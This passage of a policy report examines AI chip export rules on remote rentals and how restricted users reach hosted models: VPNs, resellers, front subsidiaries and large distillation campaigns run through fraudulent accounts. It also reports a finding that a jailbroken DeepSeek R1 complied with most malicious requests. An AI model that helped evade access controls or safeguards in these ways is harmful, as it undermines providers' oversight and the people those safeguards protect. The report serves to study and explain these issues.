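| A data centre in Virginia buys B200s from a US supplier and rents 5,000 to a Beijing company | No licence | No licence |

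BIS cannot send inspectors into a Malaysian data centre without Malaysia's consent, so it has also threatened governments. Countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower standing in the US export control system. BIS could also put the foreign companies and individuals involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. But renting computers to a Chinese company may be legal under Malaysian law, in which case Malaysia would need a law of its own before it could punish a data centre for doing so.

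### Sellers go further than the rule

Nvidia had begun restricting rentals before BIS acted. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia's partners faced a "51% non-Chinese quota". Some accounts describe this as a share of the partners' revenue. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a refusal to sell to customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese companies. Either way, a cloud company could keep a large Chinese business as long as its business elsewhere was slightly larger.

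Stan, citing CNBC, reports that after the rule took effect, some sellers told neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, that they would supply no chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. The rule permits leases below 12 million TPP, but these sellers have in effect set the limit at zero for their neocloud customers. Refusing every neocloud with Chinese tenants is simpler and safer than trusting each one to stay below the permitted level for years.

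The report relies on two unnamed people and doesn't show how many sellers have adopted the policy. Other evidence supports it, though. Thousands of B300 chips have come up for sale since 19 November, many of them originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Asian data centres are looking for American tenants, and the price of renting a B300 has fallen about 7 percent in a month. The fall could have other causes, but it is consistent with a large group of customers suddenly leaving the market.

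Some of the chips that Chinese companies rented remotely may be smuggled into China instead. The price of a rack of B300s on China's black market had already risen to $2.8 million by early November, according to Downing. Owners who have lost Chinese tenants have a new temptation to sell their chips to smugglers, who would pay extra for them. The five-country licence requirement should make new chips harder to smuggle, but it does not remove those already in the region.

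### Washington, Singapore and Beijing

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and instructed BIS to issue it. Normally BIS drafts chip rules itself and asks other departments for comments. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told the *Wall Street Journal* the statement showed the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce had blocked action on Megaspeed and chip exports for months. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied President Trump to keep export controls loose, had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive.

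John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years.

Singapore responded cautiously. A government spokesperson said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). On 17 November, two ministries said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and discussing its scope with US authorities (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). By the next day, Singapore and the United States had agreed to work on arrangements for continued "trusted access" to American technology (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026).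 Singapore seems more interested in getting better terms under the rule than in disputing whether the United States may impose it.

China has threatened countermeasures. In 2025 it restricted rare earths in response to a US rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies, and the United States then suspended the rule. On 9 November 2026, a week before announcing the new controls on rentals, the US government extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

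### Does BIS have the authority?

An opponent of the rule could argue that the House would not have needed to pass the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had power over remote access. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied instead on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and cited that act as its reason for skipping the usual notice and comment period.

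The 2018 act gives BIS a reasonable answer, because it allows the agency to list end uses that threaten national security and to restrict exports, re-exports and in-country transfers for those uses. When a supplier ships new chips to a data centre built for a Chinese tenant, the rule looks like an ordinary use of that power. The Osaka example is more doubtful because nobody ships or sells a chip, and the owner only lets a different customer log in. A court would have to accept that running another company's program changes the "use" of a server that was always meant to run other people's programs.

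A court may never decide the question. The 2018 act exempts BIS's export control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger would probably have to show that BIS had acted entirely outside the statute or violated the Constitution. Foreign data centre operators also have a commercial reason not to sue, because they depend on BIS for future licences.

Foreign governments could object under international law, as the European Community did to US export controls in 1982. The Osaka company, its building and its tenant are outside the United States, and the company's main connection to the country is the chips. The United States can answer that it is defending its security and that anyone who buys American chips accepts the conditions attached to them. That answer is weaker when the owner bought the chips before the conditions existed.

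### Were earlier rentals lawful?

Morrison Foerster warns that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past data centre projects that served Chinese companies remotely. In explaining the new control, BIS says a licence was already needed to export advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" Country Group D:5. If "for" covers chips that a data centre bought to serve a committed Chinese tenant, some past rentals involved unlicensed exports.

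The industry responds that BIS held in 2009, and again in 2014, that remote computing was not an export, and that companies signed contracts worth billions of dollars on that understanding. Wiley Rein likewise concludes that, before the new rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from offering remote computing. The 90-day period also makes more sense if the existing services were lawful, because governments do not usually invite companies to apply for permission to continue breaking the law. However, the 2009 opinion concerned the provider's service, so it may not protect the supplier that sold the provider its chips.

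### Can BIS enforce it?

Unlike a shipment of chips, a lease gives customs officers nothing to inspect at a port. To enforce section 744.24, BIS has to find out who is using a data centre, who owns that customer and how much computing it receives, often in a country where US officials have no power to demand records. This can be difficult, as even Nvidia's staff saw only a small part of the Blackwells that Megaspeed had imported. If McGuire is right, BIS also opposed the rule.

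Nearly all the chips come from a few American companies and their authorised sellers, which gives the government a large advantage in enforcing the rule. Those sellers face penalties if they ignore warning signs, and their refusal to supply neoclouds with Chinese tenants suggests that the threat is working. BIS therefore doesn't need to watch every data centre itself. But sellers lose track of their chips after a few resales, and they have little influence over an owner who doesn't plan to buy more. Enforcement will probably be strongest against growing companies that need new chips and weakest against established ones.

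### Who bears the cost?

The five-country requirement affects many customers with no connection to China. A Thai university or a Brazilian bank that wants its own AI servers now depends on its supplier getting a licence, which was not needed before. A locally owned cloud company must also wait, while its American competitor can install chips freely. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that the crackdown could end South-East Asia's data centre boom.

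Supporters can reply that the alternative had drawbacks too, because smugglers used companies in these countries to get chips into China. The US exemption also lets a customer in Malaysia keep renting the latest chips from an American provider, and falling rental prices help even customers who are not Chinese. These replies are more persuasive for people who only need computing power than for countries that want to own data centres. Singapore's talks may produce faster licensing or an exemption for companies that Singapore vouches for, which would reduce the burden without abandoning the control.

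### What remains open

Small leases remain legal, and so do rentals of chips located in the United States. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Virginia is none of these, so a Beijing company can apparently still rent thousands of Blackwell chips there without anyone needing a licence. Cloud companies in the United States may turn such customers away to avoid political trouble, but section 744.24 does not require them to. Congress could close this gap with a remote access law.

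Any rule based on headquarters is vulnerable to hidden ownership. The duty to look for indirect control should catch an ordinary chain of subsidiaries, but it is less likely to catch a front company whose registered owner secretly acts for someone in China. Using such a front would be evasion, but the provider would be liable only if it knew or avoided finding out. A company with Chinese founders and investors but a genuine headquarters in Singapore may lawfully fall outside the test. The suspended affiliates rule would not help much there, since it concerns companies owned by those on the government's blacklists.

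Some chips are also outside the control. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the performance limits that define an advanced chip, so data centres in South-East Asia that rent H20s to Alibaba and ByteDance appear to be unaffected. Chinese-made chips are another alternative, and the rule tries to limit their supply at the factory. BIS presumes that the most advanced processors leaving a foundry are restricted AI chips unless the maker can show otherwise, and the rule gives designers in China and other restricted countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption. This should make it harder for Chinese designers to use the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, but it won't stop factories in China from producing chips for them.

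Hosted models fit the rule least well, but the more natural reading is that ordinary use of one needs no licence. "Indirect access" could in theory include asking an American chatbot a question, since this uses an American company's computing power. But BIS says its aim is to stop Chinese companies from using large amounts of computing to train advanced models, and a customer who receives only answers does not control the chips in that way. The rule covers a Chinese developer that rents chips abroad to run its own chatbot, once it passes the limit, but not an independent American or Japanese company that runs a Chinese open-weight model for its own customers.

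The rule also does not stop companies from moving trained models across borders. The AI Diffusion Rule had created an export classification for the weights of some advanced models, but BIS has now removed it. A company in Beijing that trained its model under a permitted lease can copy the weights back to China, and a company that cannot get enough chips to train a model can still try to use someone else's model remotely.

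## Using hosted models from places where they are not offered

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, but people and companies there use them through resellers, foreign offices and accounts registered elsewhere.

### Who imposes the block

Sometimes the user's own government blocks a model. China blocks ChatGPT's website, and in 2023 it told its large technology companies not to offer the service.

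In other cases the provider declines to serve a country. OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries that leaves out China, Russia and Iran, and Anthropic has similar limits. Someone who gets around these limits breaks the company's terms of use, but not necessarily the law.

A government can also order a provider not to serve particular people. US sanctions can forbid American companies from serving people on a blacklist, and a company that serves them anyway is itself breaking the law. The United States has no such general order for Chinese users of AI models.

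In Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI responded by blocking connections from Italy. The order bound OpenAI but did not forbid Italians to use ChatGPT.

A change in a provider's terms can turn arbitrage into evasion. In early 2025 a Chinese company could open an Anthropic account through a Singapore subsidiary, because Anthropic restricted access based on where the customer was. Since September 2025 the same account has broken Anthropic's terms, which now restrict access based on who owns the customer.

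### What a provider can observe

Geoblocking means refusing or limiting a service based on the user's apparent location. A provider cannot directly observe where a user is, so it relies on indirect evidence.

| What the provider sees | What it suggests | Why it is weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The country the connection comes from | A virtual private network (VPN) passes traffic through a computer elsewhere, and many travellers and companies use one for ordinary reasons |
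| Phone number | The country that issued the number | People can buy foreign numbers online |
| Payment | The country of the bank or card | A reseller or colleague can pay, and one card can cover many users |
| Company records | Where the customer is registered | The records may name a subsidiary or front company and not its owner |

Early versions of ChatGPT required both an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) describes how sellers in restricted countries soon offered both, along with ready-made accounts.

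The evidence is stronger when a provider can compare many accounts. One customer with a foreign phone number could be a traveller, but hundreds of accounts that share payment methods and send near-identical requests at the same times probably belong to one organisation. Providers are therefore more likely to catch a large campaign than to catch a student who asks a few questions a day.

### The main routes

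People reach a hosted model from a restricted place in four main ways.

- Masked location: the user's connection appears to come from a permitted country. This is cheap and suits individuals.
- Resellers: an intermediary holds the accounts and passes on requests and answers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory by three US security agencies, describes a grey market of such services, known as "transfer stations".
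- Foreign subsidiaries: a company's office in a permitted country opens the account, and staff at headquarters may share it.
- Cloud partners: a cloud company sells the same model under its own contract, which may allow customers whom the model's developer refuses.

Resellers are hard to shut down because they spread their traffic over many accounts and several cloud platforms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. The network also mixed AI developers' requests with those of unrelated customers, which helped hide the developers' requests.

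### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's ban on ChatGPT, from 31 March to 28 April 2023, let economists compare behaviour before and after a sudden block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed 8,193 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. About 1,800 were in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. The economists subtracted the change in activity in Austria and France from the change in Italy, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all three countries equally.

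They found a drop in releases, which are versions of a program ready for others to install. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points over the first two working days. The average for this group was 2.4 percent, so they reported that output had fallen by about half. They found no significant difference over the next three working days, in total activity, or among users who listed no organisation.

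Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had lost time looking for ways around the block. They used data from other European Union countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On a 100-point scale, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above that estimate on the first working day and averaged about 21 points above it over the week. Use of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, barely changed through its publicly listed entry points but rose by roughly a tenth through unlisted ones, which are harder to block.

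A year later the same economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and used broader measures of output. This time they found no significant overall effect on output. Less experienced programmers, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, seemed to do better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points from an average of 23.4 percent, although this result was marginally significant. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced programmers closed fewer "issues", GitHub's name for reported bugs and tasks.

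The data do not show which programmers used ChatGPT or which of them got around the ban, and a search for VPNs does not prove that anyone used one. Other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, stayed available. The second paper covers only the four working days before the Easter weekend, so it cannot show how people adapted over a longer period.

*Beyond Code* (2025), a newer study of the ban's effect on software developers, estimated that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7 percent immediately afterwards. It also found that VPN searches rose during the ban and returned to normal once it ended. The study notes that workarounds reduce the measured effect of a ban. For example, if a third of Italian users had kept their access and lost nothing, an average fall of 8.7 percent would mean a fall of about 13 percent for everyone else. The three papers disagree about productivity, but all found increased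 interest in circumvention tools.

### ChatGPT in scientific papers

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy tested whether OpenAI's country list kept scientists from using ChatGPT. They took thousands of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. The polished versions overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers then ran the classifier on preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before journal review. Their main comparison covered about 78,000 preprints posted between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and March 2024.

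By August 2023 the classifier detected ChatGPT use in about 22 percent of preprints from China and 11 percent of those from countries with legal access. The table gives the gap in percentage points after the researchers adjusted for each paper's field and month. A positive number means more use where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT.

| Preprints compared | 30 November 2022 to 5 February 2023 | Whole period |
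|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 0.0 | +7.9 |
| Physics, computing and related fields | −2.1 (not significant) | +2.2 |
| Asian countries where English is not an official language | −0.7 (not significant) | +2.2 |

The first column shows no significant difference. It is the better test because ChatGPT was then the only major public chatbot. The gap in the second column appeared before the first major Chinese chatbot opened to the public on 31 August 2023, but Chinese models could account for some of the later use.

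The main difficulty is that scientists in some countries need ChatGPT more than those in others. A Chinese biologist who must publish in English gains more from it than a British one, so a block could reduce use in China and still leave it above the British level. Bao and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing Asian countries with similar needs, such as China and South Korea, and still found no sign that the restrictions had reduced use. The comparison helps, but China and South Korea differ in other ways, and more than 80 percent of the preprints from restricted countries came from China.

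The method has other weaknesses. The classifier wrongly flagged between 2 and 4.5 percent of preprints that predate ChatGPT. It detects only edited abstracts, so it misses scientists who used ChatGPT for other work. Polishing an abstract takes only a few minutes of access, which even a strict block might fail to prevent. The finding may not apply to a business that needs reliable daily access to build a product on the same model.

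### OpenAI's cut-off and Microsoft's cloud

OpenAI did not offer its API in China but kept detecting traffic from there. On 9 July 2024, it began taking further steps to block API traffic from unsupported countries.

Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud under its own terms. It said at the time that its service had not changed and that eligible customers in China could still use models running in its data centres outside China. A Chinese company that lost its OpenAI account could therefore still lawfully buy access to similar models from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner.

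Chinese developers continued to obtain answers from OpenAI's models after the cut-off. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training a Chinese model on answers from o1, which OpenAI had launched that September. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to help train a smaller model. Both examples come from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The researchers may not have evaded a block, since they could have gained access through Microsoft or a colleague abroad.

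Two years after the cut-off, a large and determined user could still access OpenAI's models. The September 2026 advisory states that the Chinese company Z.AI had collected billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from GPT-5.5 by the middle of this year. It lists cloud providers among the routes Chinese developers use.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

In September 2025, Anthropic began restricting access to its models based on a customer's ownership, not just its location. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that companies from excluded countries had kept using the models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The new terms bar any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an excluded country, wherever it operates. That includes companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies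 headquartered in such a country.

Companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran had no access to Anthropic's services even before it barred Chinese-owned entities, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The change mattered most for foreign branches of Chinese groups, and The Decoder named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies it could affect. OpenAI had cut off Chinese traffic a year earlier, so the new element was restricting access based on ownership, although Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's move the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China.

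The 50 percent threshold leaves some cases unclear. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60 percent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 percent of a software firm in Malaysia. Multiplying the shares gives the Beijing company 36 percent of the Malaysian firm, which is below the threshold. Tracing control would instead bring the firm under the restriction, because the Beijing company controls the holding company, which controls the firm. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement which method it uses, though the announcement's broader wording about control would probably cover this firm. A company owned by Chinese individuals but headquartered in Singapore is harder to classify.

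In February 2026, Anthropic repeated that it offered no commercial access to Claude, its family of models, in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A ban based on ownership depends on customers giving their real names, so it does little against resellers that open accounts under false ones. By 2026 Anthropic was reporting far more traffic from such resellers.

### How distillation makes access last

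Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger one, the "teacher". A developer writes questions, collects the teacher's answers, discards the bad ones, and trains the student to produce answers like the rest. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. After that, they no longer needed o1 for the skills Qwen had learned. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

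Developers can use a teacher model for more than writing answers. Anthropic found accounts using Claude to grade another model's work, which gives a developer the scores needed for reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for better attempts. Other accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which can be used to train a student model to reason step by step.

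Training one model (the student) on the answers of a hosted model (the teacher) weakens the usual advantage of keeping a model on the provider's own servers. A provider can close an account in seconds, but it cannot take back answers that a customer has saved or remove what a student has learned from them. If the student's developer publishes its weights, anyone can run the student. It may also lack the teacher's safeguards, such as refusals to help with biological weapons.

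Distillation copies only selected skills from a leading model, and the developer still needs chips to train the student model. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges.

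| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and censorship-safe answers to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched some of Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

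None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the dispute within a longer argument about the line between fraud and normal industry practice. Fraudulent accounts are easier to condemn than distillation itself, which is legal and common. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their output to build competing models, but breaking those terms is a contractual matter.

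Anthropic (2026) later reported on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) reports that the company counted five distillation campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges, about 12 times the February total, and attributed 151 million of the exchanges to Alibaba. Better detection may explain some of the increase, and the two counts cover different companies and periods.

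These numbers come from a company that supports export controls on China and competes with the developers it accuses. They also do not measure how much any student model improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

### The US government's response

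US officials first raised the matter privately at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, where Commerce Department staff warned Chinese regulators that some collection of American models' output could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against real theft but made no concrete commitment, according to the US official who described the exchange to Reuters.

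In a joint advisory published on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek had launched R1. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, though the advisory does not explain the discrepancy.

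The agencies' advisory recommended that American AI companies detect suspicious accounts and prompts, share intelligence with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. It imposes no duty on providers and no penalty on the companies it names. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on distillation. The chip rule that followed in November does not appear to cover ordinary use of hosted models.

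Providers have therefore done most of the enforcement. In October Anthropic introduced a feature that stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning, according to Zhou. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that its new methods cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. A campaign that once gathered 100 million exchanges would then gather 1 to 10 million, which may still be useful, since the Shanghai project needed only about 5,000 selected answers. The reduction will matter more to a developer that wants to copy a broad range of skills.

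### How much does distillation matter?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security cites the view of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, that distillation may partly explain how Chinese companies come close to American performance with far less computing power.

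Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of the GLM-5.5 model, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The delay suggests that Z.AI depended on American models to some extent, since blocking distillation should otherwise have made little difference.

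The same report also contains evidence for the other side. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times its size. Moonshot, whose main worry is computing power, expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas chips.

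Some of the most troubling uses do not require a model as good as the best American ones. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A small model trained this way to do one military task well may need only a modest amount of data, and providers are least likely to notice collection on that scale.

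### What blocks cost ordinary users

Blocks most affect people who follow the rules. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks. During Italy's ban, a programmer at such a company could lose access to ChatGPT at work, while a freelancer could use one of these tools to regain it in minutes. Losing one account matters even less to someone who is using thousands to distill a model.

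People who use resellers may lose their money if the provider closes the account, and the reseller can read whatever they type. Some can run an open-weight model instead, but the best hosted models are more capable.

The measured harm to science from blocked access is small. Bao and colleagues found that biomedical preprints with signs of ChatGPT use ranked about two percentile points higher for views and downloads, with no significant gain in citations or journal quality. But they studied text editing with a 2023 model. Scientists now use AI to write code and solve research problems, so a block in 2026 probably hinders them much more.

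Anthropic's ownership rule also excludes people because of their employer. An engineer at a game studio in Singapore loses access if a Chinese company owns most of the studio. Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or help intelligence services wherever it operates. That concern is serious for a company with military customers and less convincing for a game studio, but Anthropic cannot easily check what every Chinese-owned customer will do with a model.

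Covert countermeasures could harm researchers in permitted countries too. Someone who sends Claude thousands of similar questions to test it for bias may look like a distiller. The researcher can appeal or choose another model if Anthropic refuses the requests, but may unknowingly publish false results if a provider follows the US agencies' advice and subtly alters its answers.

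## Downloaded models, training abroad and companies that relocate

A provider can cut off a customer who uses its model over a network, but not someone who has already downloaded a copy. Developers can also avoid a rule by training a model where the law is looser and bringing it back, or by moving the company.

### Why blocking DeepSeek's app left its model available

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, both as an online service and as open weights that anyone may copy, change and sell. Within weeks, several governments had restricted DeepSeek's app. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, after DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it. Australia, Taiwan and Texas barred the app from government devices. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea in February at the privacy regulator's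 urging, and resumed them in April.

The model itself stayed available. Microsoft and Amazon had added R1 to their clouds by the end of January, and the search company Perplexity ran it on servers outside China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that employees were not allowed to use DeepSeek's app, while Microsoft was offering the model to its cloud customers.

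Whether this counts as regulatory arbitrage depends on what a government wanted to prevent. Italy and South Korea were worried about personal data. Someone who uses R1 on an Amazon server sends nothing to DeepSeek, so this use is consistent with the purpose of the two countries' restrictions.

A government that objects to the model itself has a harder problem. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, reported that a later version of R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. A cloud company can add its own filters, but someone who runs a private copy can leave them out.

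Governments have some control over the use of very large models. R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs a server with several data-centre chips, so most people depend on a company to run it, and a government can regulate such companies on its own territory. DeepSeek also published much smaller distilled versions that are far less capable but run on a laptop, and no regulator could realistically find every private copy of those.

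### The US control on closed weights

The United States once tried to control model files directly, but only those of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to anyone abroad.

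BIS reasoned that the weights hold much of a model's value. Competitors can often read about a model's design or work it out, but producing the weights takes a huge training run. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of that run for almost nothing. BIS applied the requirement even to allies because it saw some risk of theft everywhere. It planned to judge applications by the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security.

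The control covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, and developers typically get around 40 percent of that speed. At that rate, 20,000 H100s would need about five months to reach the threshold.

BIS excluded open weights from the control. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved.

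BIS dropped the rule before anyone had to comply and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so there is no evidence of how well the control would have worked. The control would have mattered most for companies that store their weights in foreign data centres. A customer abroad who only sends questions to a model receives no weights, so it would not have stopped ordinary use of hosted models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

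*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months.

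With gaps this short, a rule that restricts only closed models mostly delays access. Suppose a government bars a company from using a new closed model on 1 January. If the current gaps persist, the company can download an open model of similar general ability around April, and one with similar cybersecurity skills by about August. The AI Diffusion Rule gave exporters four months to comply, and at today's pace an open model could match a newly restricted closed one in general ability sooner than that.

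A delay can still be useful. If a closed model is unusually good at finding security flaws, six months gives software companies time to use it and repair their products before attackers have an equivalent. The real gap may also be wider than benchmark scores indicate, because developers can tune a model to do well on them and because leading laboratories have stronger models they have not released. It could widen further if providers stop distillation, which some developers of open models have used to catch up.

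Extending such a rule to American open models would barely lengthen the delay, because the best open model is Chinese. Users abroad would lose Ergo but could still use Kimi. A government that instead stopped its companies from using Chinese open models would leave them with American ones, which are about three months behind in ability. Neither measure would remove copies that people already have.

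### Training abroad: *Getty Images v Stability AI*

A developer that trains a model on photographs has to copy them first. Copyright law lets owners control copying, but each country's law generally covers only copying within its borders. A developer can therefore make the copies in one country and bring only the finished weights to another.

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the British company Stability AI over this kind of arrangement. It alleged that Stability had taken millions of pictures from its websites to train Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled on the case, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, in the High Court in November 2025.

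Stability accepted that it had trained on at least some of Getty's pictures. It had downloaded the training images to rented Amazon computers, where the chips made further temporary copies. But there was no evidence that any of this had happened in the United Kingdom, so Getty dropped its claim about training shortly before closing arguments. Stability was a British company, but that made no difference because the law depended on where the copying took place.

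Getty then relied on a rule about imports. UK law forbids people to import or distribute an "infringing copy" commercially if they know or have reason to believe that it is one. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have broken copyright. The rule prevents a simple kind of arbitrage, such as printing pirated books in another country and shipping them to Britain. Getty argued that the rule also covered Stable Diffusion's weights.

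Stability replied that only a physical object could be an "article". Smith disagreed, because the statute counts electronic storage "in any medium" as copying and she thought owners would lose protection if the import rule ignored electronic copies.

Getty lost because Smith held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work. In an earlier case, a memory chip counted as an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second that it held video game data. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held Getty's pictures. One dataset used in training was about 220 terabytes, about 64,000 times the size of an early version's weights, which were 3.44 gigabytes.

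Getty's barrister, Lindsay Lane, argued that the law should stop people from infringing copyright abroad and then importing the results. Smith answered that Parliament could not have meant the rule to cover a model that was not itself a copy.

Another copyright owner might do better with evidence that a model had memorised its works. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical versions of some training images, but Getty did not claim that the model had memorised any of Getty's images. A week after Smith's ruling, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised.

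### What Getty could win on appeal

In December 2025, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in a second High Court ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. She called the issue a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers might differ. She also had the order state that Getty had abandoned the training claims, so that nobody could later suggest she had decided them. The case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

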